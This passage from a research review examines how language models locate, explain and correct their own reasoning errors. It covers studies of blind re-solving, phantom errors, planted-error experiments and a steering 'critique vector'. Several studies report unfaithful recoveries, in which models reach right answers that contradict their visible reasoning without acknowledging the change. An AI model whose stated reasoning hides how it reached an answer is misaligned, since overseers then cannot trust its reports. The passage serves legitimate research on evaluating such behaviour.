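A month later, a group mostly at Meta got much better results from having models locate their own errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested a method called Thought-ICS on eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models wrote their solutions one step at a time, each step being a single observation, calculation or deduction. If an outside check found the final answer wrong, the model was told so and had to name its first faulty step. The system then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left.

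Three other models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, each identified the first error to provide a reference for judging the chosen locations. The three agreed exactly in 51% of cases and to within one step in 74%. When they disagreed, the earliest step any of them named became the reference. The larger models' choices clustered around this step. Between 60% and 80% of choices left a beginning free of the first error, compared with 30% to 45% when models wrote ordinary continuous traces and had to quote the faulty passage.

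Neither figure quite measures accuracy. A clean beginning only requires a choice at or before the reference step, so a model that always chose step 1 would score perfectly. The clustering suggests that the larger models weren't doing this. The reference step also tends to be too early, because one judge's false alarm can move it, so some correct choices would count as too late.

Continuing from an error-free beginning led to the right answer two to four times as often as continuing from one that still contained the error. Part of this gap may come from differences between the problems, because a model probably misses its first error more often on problems that are also harder to finish. The PaLM 2 experiment holds the problems constant by cutting the same traces both at the true mistake and at random. Cutting at the true mistake produced 1.7 to 3.5 times as many corrections, which suggests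 that the position of the cut matters.

A model's own error location helps in the Thought-ICS method and hurts in Li's, plausibly because the two treat the faulty text differently. Thought-ICS uses the location to decide what to delete, so an early enough choice removes the error from view. Li's models received a hint about a solution that they could still see. This is only a conjecture, because the models, tasks and quality of the locations also differed.

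Even with good error locations, the method produced no net gain at first when the models also had to detect their own errors. With a single self-check, they flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and accepted 66.9% of right ones. The loop then made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Sometimes a model rejected its answer but could not find a faulty step when asked for one. Of the initially right answers that left the loop this way, 51.3% ended up wrong. Samanta and colleagues got a net gain only after they restored the original answer whenever the model's verdict and its search disagreed or the model ran out of attempts.

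### What an explanation adds to a location

A model can know which step is wrong without knowing what is wrong with it. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much an explanation of the error helps when the model is already told its location. Nemotron-3-super, an open reasoning model from Nvidia, attempted each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, 64 times. A panel of four other open models read the 1,920 traces and reported defects in 877 of them. Nemotron then attempted the problem again with each flagged trace in view. In one condition it received only the numbers of the suspect steps, and in the other it also received the panel's account of what went wrong and how serious it was.

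Second attempts were right 71.2% of the time with step numbers alone and 76.2% with the full account. The full account led to more corrections and fewer new errors. Of the 372 answers that had been wrong, 181 became right with the full account and 146 with step numbers alone. Of the 505 that had been right, 18 became wrong with the full account and 27 with step numbers alone. Averaged over problems, the full account's advantage was 4.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.3 to 6.1.

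The benefit may not come from understanding the mistake, because some of the panel's accounts contained the corrected value. No human had checked the accounts. They also came from another party, so the experiment doesn't show that a model gains as much from explaining an error to itself.

The panel's labels give a rough breakdown of these failures in a recent reasoning model. In 927 of 3,384 defects, the model reasoned at length from a false premise and never corrected it. Another 111 were errors that it corrected before they spread, and in 59 cases it noticed an error but failed to find the source.

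Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, told a model that it had made an error and where, but left the explanation and repair to the model. While the model writes a derivation, their program picks out equations and evaluates both sides numerically. When the sides differ, the program deletes whatever follows the faulty line and inserts a short note in the model's own voice, with a statement that the line is wrong, the two unequal values and a promise to redo the step.

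In a test on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, a program checked each equation in a model's derivation and gave the model notes on the line and size of any discrepancy. The test used three open models and ran each problem five times. Overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the strongest model and by 1.4 and 3.0 points for the other two. Among wrong answers in which the program found a bad equation, 21% to 51% were corrected with the notes, depending on the model. So at least about half of these answers stayed wrong, even though the model had been given the location and size of the discrepancy. Because the program checks each equation by itself, it can't detect a misread question or a bad strategy, and a derivation with one bad equation may have other faults that the notes don't mention.

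The share of wrong answers recovered also overstates the notes' effect, since some of those answers would have been right on a second run even without them. A fairer measure compares accuracy on flagged answers with and without the notes, which raised it by 6.0 to 10.2 points. For the strongest model, about 82% of the net gain came from problems it solved on some unaided runs but not others.

### Solving the problem again

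A model that solves a problem only some of the time can correct a wrong answer just by trying again, without locating the error or even detecting that there was one. This is blind re-solving, as in the pen trace, where the model identified the subtraction as the error but recalculated everything. Li suspected something similar in Claude 3 Haiku, and described it as correcting errors "accidentally".

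A model can correct some of its errors just by solving the problems again from scratch. As an invented example, suppose a model faces 100 easy problems, each of which it solves 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, each of which it solves 20% of the time. On average it gets 10 easy and 80 hard problems wrong. If it tries those 90 again, it will get about 9 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones right, which corrects 28% of its errors. If it gets three fresh attempts at each problem and one success is enough, it will correct 54%. Li's models corrected 27% and 29% of their errors on one unaided attempt (DeepSeek-Chat aside) and 61% to 68% over several rounds, and rates of that size are possible without any diagnosis.

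The baseline for such a comparison has to come from restarts on the same failed problems, not from the model's overall accuracy. In the example, overall accuracy is 55%, but a single restart corrects errors at half that rate, because the failed problems are mostly ones that are hard for the model.

The control compares diagnosis with restarting on problems the model first answered incorrectly. In one condition, the model names an error in its trace and continues from that diagnosis. In the other, it receives only the original problem. Both conditions use the same number of attempts and the same success criterion, so three rounds of reflection are compared with three restarts. If *D* is the share of errors corrected after a diagnosis and *B* is the share corrected by restarts, then *D* − *B* is what diagnosing contributed.

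In a restart the model writes out the whole solution, while in a repair it may redo only the last few lines, so the experimenter should also compare the two at equal amounts of text. The test has to include answers that were right, because a method that changes answers freely can't lose accuracy on a sample of wrong ones. It also helps to add a condition in which the model receives a false error location. If that works as well as the location the model chose itself, the benefit comes from being prompted to look again, not from the step named.

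Tyen and colleagues' random cuts come close to this control, but they keep part of the old solution, which may include the error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their retry experiment has no blind condition, so its gain over the original 57.6% accuracy on flagged traces may partly come from having a second attempt. But their data include 63 other attempts at the same problem for each flagged trace, and the success rate of those attempts approximates that of a blind restart.

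If the difference were zero, the diagnoses could still be correct, because a model might identify its error and do no better than it would by starting over. A negative difference would mean that diagnosing made the results worse, perhaps by keeping the model on an approach it should have dropped. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether their method is "genuine self-correction" or a structured form of resampling.

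### The model's own errors and other people's

A model that fails to correct its own error may lack the knowledge to do so, or may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions ("1 + 1 is 3") to faulty steps in longer solutions. Tsui defined the *blind spot* as the relative drop in the success rate when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. On one set of school problems, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 69.2% of errors in the user's message and 59.9% of those in its own reply, a blind spot of 13%.

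Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models could often correct an error but did not do so when it was in text that appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training.

Tsui also found a direction in two small models along which their internal activations differ depending on whether an error appears in the user's turn or the model's own. Pushing the activations along this direction, towards those for errors in the user's turn, made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. Adding "Wait" barely moves the activations along this direction, so it seems to prompt correction through a different mechanism.

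Most reasoning models show a small blind spot, or a negative one, meaning they do slightly better with errors in their own text than with errors in the user's message. The 8-billion-parameter R1 is a partial exception. On the trivial questions, it corrected 90.6% of the errors in the user's message but 46.2% of those in its own reply.

The large averages come from planted errors, which the model did not make. When errors that models had made and failed to correct were presented as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how often a model overlooks an error it could have corrected. In the other cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge to correct the error, or may have had it and not used it.

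Tsui scored final answers, not the step that a model blamed, so models could also have corrected errors here by blind re-solving. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can naturally work the problem from the beginning, but when the error is in its own reply, it continues that reply and is most likely to stop after a stated answer. The speaker and the start of a new turn always change together in this design, so some of the blind spot may be a difference in how readily models start over.

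## Announced errors that change nothing or were never errors

In most of the repair experiments, someone other than the model decided that it should recheck its work. Reasoning models also recheck their work unprompted, and when they do, the answer usually stays the same. They may be expressing doubt out of habit, or there may usually have been no error to fix.

### Second thoughts after a first answer

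In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often further reasoning changes an answer that a model has already reached. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model then marked every line in each trace that gave a candidate answer, meaning the requested quantity or something one trivial step away from it. It was told not to judge whether the answer was right. People checked 426 of these extractions and accepted 94%.

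Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. A program checks both answers and sorts the reflection into one of five types:

- right, then right again
- wrong, then the same wrong answer
- wrong, then right
- wrong, then a different wrong answer
- right, then wrong

The first two types, which are "confirmatory", made up over 90% of reflections. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2%.

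These figures don't measure how often diagnoses are false, because a reflection need not claim an error. A model that writes "let me verify this another way" and gets the same answer has produced a confirmatory reflection, and so has one that only restates its answer. The 2% is also a share of all reflections, including those that started from a right answer and had nothing to correct. If, hypothetically, 85 of 100 reflections started from a right answer, two corrections would be 13% of the 15 possible. Kang and colleagues report the rate after wrong answers only for two small models that they fine-tuned on reasoning traces, for which the next candidate answer was right 3.6% to 5.9% of the time.

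Rare corrections can still add up over a long trace. When Kang and colleagues stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past that answer therefore eliminated about a fifth of the model's errors. That may be a slight overestimate, because the program that detected candidate answers could have stopped some traces too early.

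The method also misses everything before the first candidate answer. If a model corrects 12 × 8 before it reaches the subtraction, Kang and colleagues would not count the correction. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) includes such intermediate results and reports a similar pattern. According to GPT-5's labels, about 85% to 95% of Qwen3-8B's rechecks confirmed what the model had already written.

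Some of these doubts seem nearly optional. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied passages in which a model questions its work and then affirms it. The first word of such a passage tended to have a lower probability than that of other reflections, and when the researchers sampled alternatives at the same point, the model often continued with the solution. Blocking the word "wait" wherever its probability was low shortened outputs from five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with accuracy nearly unchanged.

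But a model can also be wrong when it affirms its reasoning. In one of their examples, a model counts the ways to shelve 3 mathematics books and 5 English books if each subject has to stay together. It doubts its reasoning, recalculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4320 and writes "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is correct, but the formula lets the English books be split up. The correct count is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1440.

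### When the model does change course

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked only at doubts that lead somewhere. For them, a trace contains a reasoning shift if it has both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a material revision, such as a new method or a rejected hypothesis. A filter searched for the cues, and GPT-4o judged whether a revision followed. A remark that changes nothing therefore never counts. The traces, over a million of them, came mainly from small Qwen and Llama models at successive stages of reinforcement learning. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car.

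Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces. For the smallest model, which produced most of the data, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one.

The mix of tasks explains much of that contrast. The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift, and by the published counts those puzzles made up about 83% of its shifted traces. In mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, and a gap of about 8 points remained after d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for which problem the model was solving. In crosswords, accuracy was 20.1% with a shift and 9.6% without, but with the same control the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

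Even the gap in mathematics doesn't show that changing course does harm. Two attempts at the same problem can differ in whether the first few steps went wrong, and a model that responded to its errors would change course mostly in the attempts that started badly. The instructions for mathematics also capped the output at 750 tokens, which leaves little room to finish a second approach. Larger models had similar gaps in mathematics, though the figures for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to use because d'Aliberti and Ribeiro give its shift rate as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

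General uncertainty is a rival explanation for why models reconsider. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured it as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Shifts were more common in uncertain traces for crosswords and Rush Hour, but less common for mathematics. Shifts didn't reliably improve accuracy at any level of uncertainty. In the most uncertain fifth of mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero once the analysis controlled for the problem. In the other four fifths, traces with a shift were 22.9 points less accurate.

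Prompting the model to reconsider worked better than its spontaneous shifts. On a second pass with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step, the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gains were larger where the first pass had been uncertain. Extra room to reason might explain the improvement, but re-solving the problems from scratch cannot, because fresh attempts would average 32.2% again. The added instruction named no step or kind of error, so it did not give the model a diagnosis.

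### Starting over without saying what went wrong

A model can change its approach without saying why. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, labelled 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning by role, nearly all of them automatically. The roles include *self-monitoring* (checking for errors), *causal attribution* (saying why an attempt failed) and *strategy regulation* (changing the approach as a result). Self-monitoring was common in DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the other two were much rarer. Many traces started again without identifying why the previous attempt had failed. Such a restart implies that something was wrong but doesn't specify what or where. The automatic labels agreed less well with experts on rare categories, including causal attribution, so its exact frequency is uncertain.

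In one of the exceptions, R1 gave a fuller diagnosis. While solving a geometry problem, it identified a mismatch: a quadrilateral was supposed to have an area of 288, but the triangle containing it had an area of only 81 by the coordinates R1 was using. R1 then wrote that the coordinates came from the code for drawing the diagram, which used a different scale, and started over without them.

Chen and colleagues also examined what R1 and QwQ, another open reasoning model, did after giving a first answer. R1's checks corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively, so these counts may not apply to later models.

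The researchers then took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer. Then they used instructions and examples to make the model say what had caused the failure, consider what would have happened otherwise and adjust its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases.

This is a large improvement on cases chosen because self-correction had failed, but it is weak evidence that naming the cause helped. The prompt asked for all three kinds of reflection at once. Asking a model why it failed also tells it that it failed, so it doesn't have to detect the error. All 62 answers were wrong, so the test could not show whether the same prompt damages right ones. A model that named a false cause and then solved the problem afresh would also count as a success. A blind restart from the same 62 problems would show how many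 of the 43 successes needed a diagnosis.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether models avoid a fault they have just explained. Eight models had to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people are tempted to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Three language models rejected items that copied existing questions or broke other rules. The model that had written a rejected item then explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

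The models tried to replace each of 197 rejected items in four ways, making 788 attempts. Of these, 567 failed again, and 85.36% of those failures had the same category of fault as the original. A few kinds of fault were so common that random draws from the observed mix would have matched 74.69% of the time, so the observed rate was only about 11 points higher than chance. About 61% of all attempts repeated the original category of fault. The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

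Much of this rise seems to come from having another try. A plain retry with no written reflection did about as well as two of the three conditions with self-written advice. Only the condition with a full explanation did better on average, and its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, reasoning that it was not part of the test. The riddle is one of the standard items, but o4-mini offered it again on the second attempt for the same reason. The model could state the rule against copying but misjudged whether the rule applied.

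### Errors that were never there

None of these studies counts phantom errors, because that requires knowing whether the work was sound before the model announced a mistake. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) comes closer by examining places where a reasoning model checks a recent step and explicitly corrects it, as when a model gives the weight of a chemical group as 31 and then recalculates it as 16 + 29 = 45. The steps were right 64% of the time before such a correction and 84% after it, so the corrections helped on balance. Taken at face value, though, nearly two thirds of the corrected steps were not wrong to begin with. This is not a rate of phantom errors, because some of the corrections may have refined a sound step without calling it an error.

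The best direct count comes from *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level materials science problems. Five models without reasoning training answered 1,025 text-only questions, looked for problems in their own solutions, and then revised them. Revision made 342 correct answers wrong and fixed 233 wrong ones.

| Recorded cause of a right answer becoming wrong | Share |
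|---|---|
| False critique of a correct solution | 69.6% |
| Needless change to rounding or precision | 8.7% |
| New calculation error | 6.9% |
| Confusion about the subject matter | 6.0% |
| Invented constraint | 5.4% |
| Error in extracting the answer | 3.3% |

The first row covers about 238 answers that were right until the model "corrected" a phantom error. The true number of phantom errors must be higher, because the table leaves out false critiques that did not change the result. The published accuracies imply that roughly 3,450 of the 5,125 initial answers were right. About 10% of right answers therefore became wrong, including the 7% of right answers lost to phantom errors. The models corrected about 14% of their wrong answers, but accuracy still fell overall because they started with about twice as many right answers as wrong ones. The net loss was larger on easy questions (2.6%)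 than on hard ones (1.1%).

The procedure probably encouraged false critiques. Its second round asked the model to detect issues in its solution, and a model that takes the request as a sign that issues exist will tend to report one. The rate of false critiques could be quite different for reasoning models that raise doubts unprompted.

Models change far fewer right answers to wrong ones when they can check their answers mechanically. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers to several tasks. One was Boolean satisfiability, which means finding true and false values that make a logical formula true. These values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. On this task, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 17.9% of all its answers and changed none from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions,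 it corrected 12.75% and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% of its original answers to those questions were right, so it lost more than a third of its right answers.

Easy checking may explain the contrast, but the procedures also differed. Stav and colleagues had the model write a critique before revising its answers to the reasoning questions, while for satisfiability it only had to revisit its answer. Requiring a critique may itself lead the model to report errors that aren't there.

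Researchers need to include error-free work to estimate how often a model invents errors. *CyberCorrect* (2026) does this on a small scale, with about 20 error-free tasks in each of its four categories alongside tasks that contain one known error. Researchers can't use the precision of a model's announcements to measure its rate of false announcements on error-free work, because precision also depends on how many traces are faulty.

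### What an unchanged answer leaves open

A self-diagnosis can be accurate even when the answer stays the same. Suppose a variant of the pen problem asks only for the number of full sets. The model miscalculates 12 × 8 as 98, gets 83 pens and answers 9. It then writes, "Wait, 12 × 8 is 96", gets 81 pens and answers 9 again. The diagnosis is accurate and the repair is complete, but Kang and colleagues' method would classify the passage as "right, then right again". Errors that make no difference to the answer made up most of the flawed solutions with correct answers that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics.

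Repairs can also fail after a correct diagnosis. The model may replace 98 with 96 but keep using the old figure of 83 pens. *FoE* (2026) describes reflections that a model abandons too soon, and others in which it catches a superficial error but misses the underlying one. Of the wrong answers in *MatSciBench* that stayed wrong after revision, 56.1% were repeated and 28.1% were replaced by a different wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues recorded a misidentified problem in only 9.8% of these cases.

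A check can correctly find no error. A model that writes "Let me make sure that 12 × 8 is 96," recalculates, and moves on has announced no error and has done what a careful person would do. Writing "I got the multiplication wrong" about the same correct product would announce a phantom error, even if the recalculation and the answer were identical.

To tell these cases apart, a reader has to check the wording of the remark, the work before it, and what the model then did with the step it named.

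| Case with an unchanged answer | Work before the remark | Named step afterwards | Later working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless error, repaired | Wrong at the named step | Corrected | Uses the corrected value |
| Failed repair | Wrong at the named step | Still wrong, or corrected in isolation | Keeps a wrong value |
| Wrong step blamed | Wrong at another step | Same result as before | Keeps the original error |
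| Phantom error | Sound | Same result, or a needless change | Makes no difference to the answer |
| Sound check, no error claimed | Sound | Same result as before | Continues as before |

The reason a model gives for its doubt can also help a reader judge whether an announced error is real. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) sorts self-corrections into *reactive* ones, which respond to evidence, and *proactive* ones, which start from suspicion. "There can't be 9.22 sets" gives the reader something to verify, while "let me double-check" does not. The paper sorts only traces in which the model made a real mistake and ended with the right answer, so it can't show how often suspicion leads to a phantom error.

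None of this shows whether a check that found nothing was worth making. A model might recalculate 12 × 8, or it might copy the earlier result and put the word "verified" in front, and the two can look identical on a correct trace. The difference is visible only when the product is wrong, so researchers plant errors at known steps and watch how the model continues.

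## Planted errors and whether the recovery names them

When researchers plant an error, they know in advance where it is and what answer it leads to. The method has five steps, shown here on the pen problem:

1. Take a problem that the model solves correctly, along with its trace (96 pens, then 81, then 9 sets).
2. Change one step and delete everything after it. The multiplication might become 12 × 8 = 108.
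3. Carry the change through to the end, to make sure that it matters. From 108, the model would get 93 pens and 10.33 sets, so even rounding down gives a wrong answer. Planting 98 would be a poor choice, because 9.22 rounds down to the correct 9.
4. Let the model continue from the altered text.
5. Record the final answer and, separately, what the model wrote about the error.

Having the model continue a second time, from the unaltered beginning, shows how often it reports an error when there is none. Most of the difficulty is in the fifth step, because researchers disagree about what counts as acknowledging an error.

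### Recoveries with and without an acknowledgement

In 2024, Yee and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, none of which had reasoning training. They sampled 300 correct solutions per model from each of four sets of school word problems, discarded unsuitable ones, and raised one number in each remaining solution by 1 or by 101. Annotators read the models' continuations and sorted the recoveries into faithful and unfaithful. The ranges below are shares of all continuations across the four problem sets.

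| Model | Recovered (+1) | Faithfully recovered (+1) | Recovered (+101) | Faithfully recovered (+101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73–79% | 47–72% | 94–100% | 81–96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58–68% | 1–5% | 83–97% | 1–3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32–62% | 2–7% | 79–93% | 7–22% |

Claude 3 Opus recovered from most errors, but annotators almost never judged its recoveries faithful. A model's recovery rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it acknowledges errors.

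The GPT-4 figures are harder to interpret. In the paper's main text, a recovery counts as faithful only if the model explicitly identifies its error. The annotation rules in the appendix also include cases where the model recalculates correctly or writes the right value without comment, so some of GPT-4's faithful recoveries may be silent corrections. This matters less for Claude 3 Opus, whose faithful recovery rate stayed below 5% even under the looser rules.

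How much a model acknowledges also depends on what the prompt asks for. When Yee and colleagues told Claude 3 Opus to be careful to notice and fix mistakes, its faithful recoveries rose from 2–4% to 12–17%. When they replaced ten letters in the preceding text with random characters, it recovered at least 98% of the time, but almost none of those recoveries were faithful.

GPT-4 also recovered less often when the trace had reused the error. It recovered from 95–99% of errors in copying an earlier number and 74–79% of calculation errors, but the rate fell to 26–54% when the wrong result appeared twice. Repeating the number apparently makes it look more credible or makes the model less likely to recompute it.

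### Wrong thinking followed by a right answer

A reasoning model can also silently correct an error between the end of its trace and its final reply. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues tested for this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), using Qwen3-4B and three distillations of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on R1's outputs). For each question, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace, ending the opening with a wrong calculation. The researchers put this opening at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue.

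In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted opening gives 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter distillation continued from there and ended its thinking with 10 eggs and $20. Its final reply used 3 + 4 = 7 and reached the correct answer of 9 eggs and $18, but did not mention that its thinking had reached a different result.

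The R1 distillations ended with wrong thinking but a right answer in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of cases on the harder MATH-500. On GSM8K, they corrected the error within their thinking in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases.

Phan and colleagues call corrections within the thinking "explicit", but they did not check whether the model mentioned an error. A small verification model compared the result at the end of the thinking with the correct answer, and a match counted as an explicit correction. A trace that changed 6 to 7 without comment would therefore count. When the word "Wait" was added after the error, the reasoning model wrote that something "doesn't seem right", rechecked its work using the same wrong total, and confirmed $20, which would not count even though the model had raised a doubt. The 42.7% figure therefore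 measures how often Qwen3-4B's thinking reached the correct answer, and the share of cases in which it named the error could be quite different.

Without planted errors, wrong thinking seldom led to a right answer. This happened on 1.9% of GSM8K questions for the 8-billion-parameter distillation, and every other rate was below 1%. These are percentages of all questions, including the many where the thinking was right. Among GSM8K questions with wrong thinking, recovery rates calculated from the published figures are about 5% to 11%, still far below the rates with planted errors. The count also excludes natural errors that a model fixed before its thinking ended.

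### Whether the model finds the error or solves the problem again

The duck example looks very much like blind re-solving, since the final reply works through the whole problem from the number of eggs. Phan and colleagues consider this explanation and the possibility that the models remembered the answers from training, and conclude that their controls rule out both.

The control for memorization is convincing. GPT-5 rewrote the GSM8K problems with new names, settings and numbers, so the R1 distillations could not have memorized the answers. They still gave right answers after wrong thinking in 69% to 72% of cases.

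To test whether the models were solving the problem again, the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty trace. On GSM8K the distilled models recovered in 41% to 67% of cases, somewhat less than before. But they could still redo the arithmetic, because the trace repeats the facts in the question. In the duck example, these are that the woman starts with 16 eggs, eats 3 and bakes with 4. In another control, the final reply had to begin with "Based on my thinking above". Recovery fell to between 32% and 63%, and in the duck example the model wrote those words and then calculated $18 from scratch.

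Another variant makes re-solving look more likely. When the researchers ended the thinking immediately after the planted error, the four models answered 67% to 81% of GSM8K questions correctly. Qwen3-4B got 81% right, compared with about 63% when it kept thinking from the error. This difference would be expected if the model solves the problem independently in its reply and a long faulty trace only interferes.

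A useful baseline would be the same questions with an empty thinking section. If the models answered just as many correctly, they wouldn't need to detect the error to recover from it. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) use a second test, comparing the answer a model gives after writing an explanation with the one it gives when it must answer immediately. If the duck model said $20 when forced to answer at once and $18 when free to explain, the correction would have come from the new calculation in the reply. Across six open reasoning models, they found that the reply often added reasoning that was not in the trace and often departed from the trace's conclusion. This fits the re-solving account, although it doesn't settle what happened in any particular recovery.

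### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of these recoveries. They took GSM8K training questions that a model answered correctly both with and without a planted error. In the runs with a planted error, the thinking ended wrong and the final answer was right. For each run they averaged the model's activations over the words of the final answer, giving *h*(planted) and *h*(clean). The critique vector is the average difference between the two over all questions:

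*v* = mean of [*h*(planted) − *h*(clean)]

They then added a multiple of this vector, α*v*, to the activations at one layer while the model was running. With α = 1, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors rose from 77% to nearly 90%. With α = −1, it fell to just above 50%. Adding the vector also improved error location, raising accuracy on faulty ProcessBench solutions by about 5 percentage points. When they translated the vector into the words it makes more likely, "wrongly" and "Nope" ranked near the top for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" did for the largest R1 distillation. Adding the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so not every direction associated with errors produces these gains.

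The steering results are good evidence that the vector influences how readily a model finds fault, but weaker evidence that it represents the process behind the original recoveries. The final answer agrees with the thinking in the clean runs and contradicts it in the recovered runs, so a vector that represented only this contradiction would also separate the two groups.

To test a related worry, the researchers took a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, which they had trained to tell recovered runs from clean ones, and applied it to runs where the model had failed to recover. It labelled 64% to 68% of these as recovered, which they describe as close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a probe that responded only to successful correction should have labelled nearly all of the failures as clean, so this one evidently also responds to the faulty trace. A new probe, trained only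 on recovered and failed runs, separated the two groups well, but it may just be detecting whether the final answer is right. The activations come from the final answers, which are right in the recovered runs and wrong in the failed ones.

### How the labelling rule sets the rate

The best evidence on labelling comes from Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They planted errors in correct solutions by three small models, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The tasks were GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some errors were changed numbers or operations. Others were false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. The researchers sorted the continuations into three groups:

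- **Silent bypass:** the model ignores the error and reaches the right answer.
- **Self-correction:** the model notices the error and recovers.
- **Error propagation:** the model follows the error to a wrong answer.

| Model | Task | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
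| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

The R1 distillation, the only reasoning model of the three, propagated the fewest errors on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. However, Jia and Mu planted the errors in the numbered solution that follows its thinking section, so these figures don't measure corrections inside a reasoning trace.

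For Gemma, propagation depended heavily on task difficulty. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Re-solving would also produce this pattern, since a model can ignore a faulty step more easily when it can do the problem without that step.

The split between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. A language model assigned most of the difficult labels. When Jia and Mu had it relabel all 15,336 non-propagating Gemma continuations using four versions of its instructions, the bypass share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The continuations were the same each time, so the entire difference came from the wording of the instructions.

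In one disputed case, the planted error is the claim that "not(True)" evaluates to True. The model then uses the correct value, False, without mentioning the claim. Under the main version of the instructions, the judge counts this as self-correction, because computing with the right value is treated as implicitly correcting the error. The strictest version requires more than using the right value, so the judge counts the same response as a bypass.

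Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the main labels. They agreed on 97.4%, so people can apply the distinction consistently once the criteria are clear. Of the 119 continuations in the sample with a main label of self-correction, they judged 86 (72%) to be bypasses, and they changed only 13 from bypass to self-correction. The self-correction column above is therefore too high for Gemma and probably for the other models. The 72% rate can't be generalized to all the reported self-corrections, because the sample deliberately included many disputed cases.

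The annotators also found that 14 of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations labelled as propagation were bypasses, mislabelled because the program that extracted the answers had misread them. From a small random sample, they estimated the propagation rate on these tasks at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. The 24% rate was still higher than the rates on MMLU and GSM8K.

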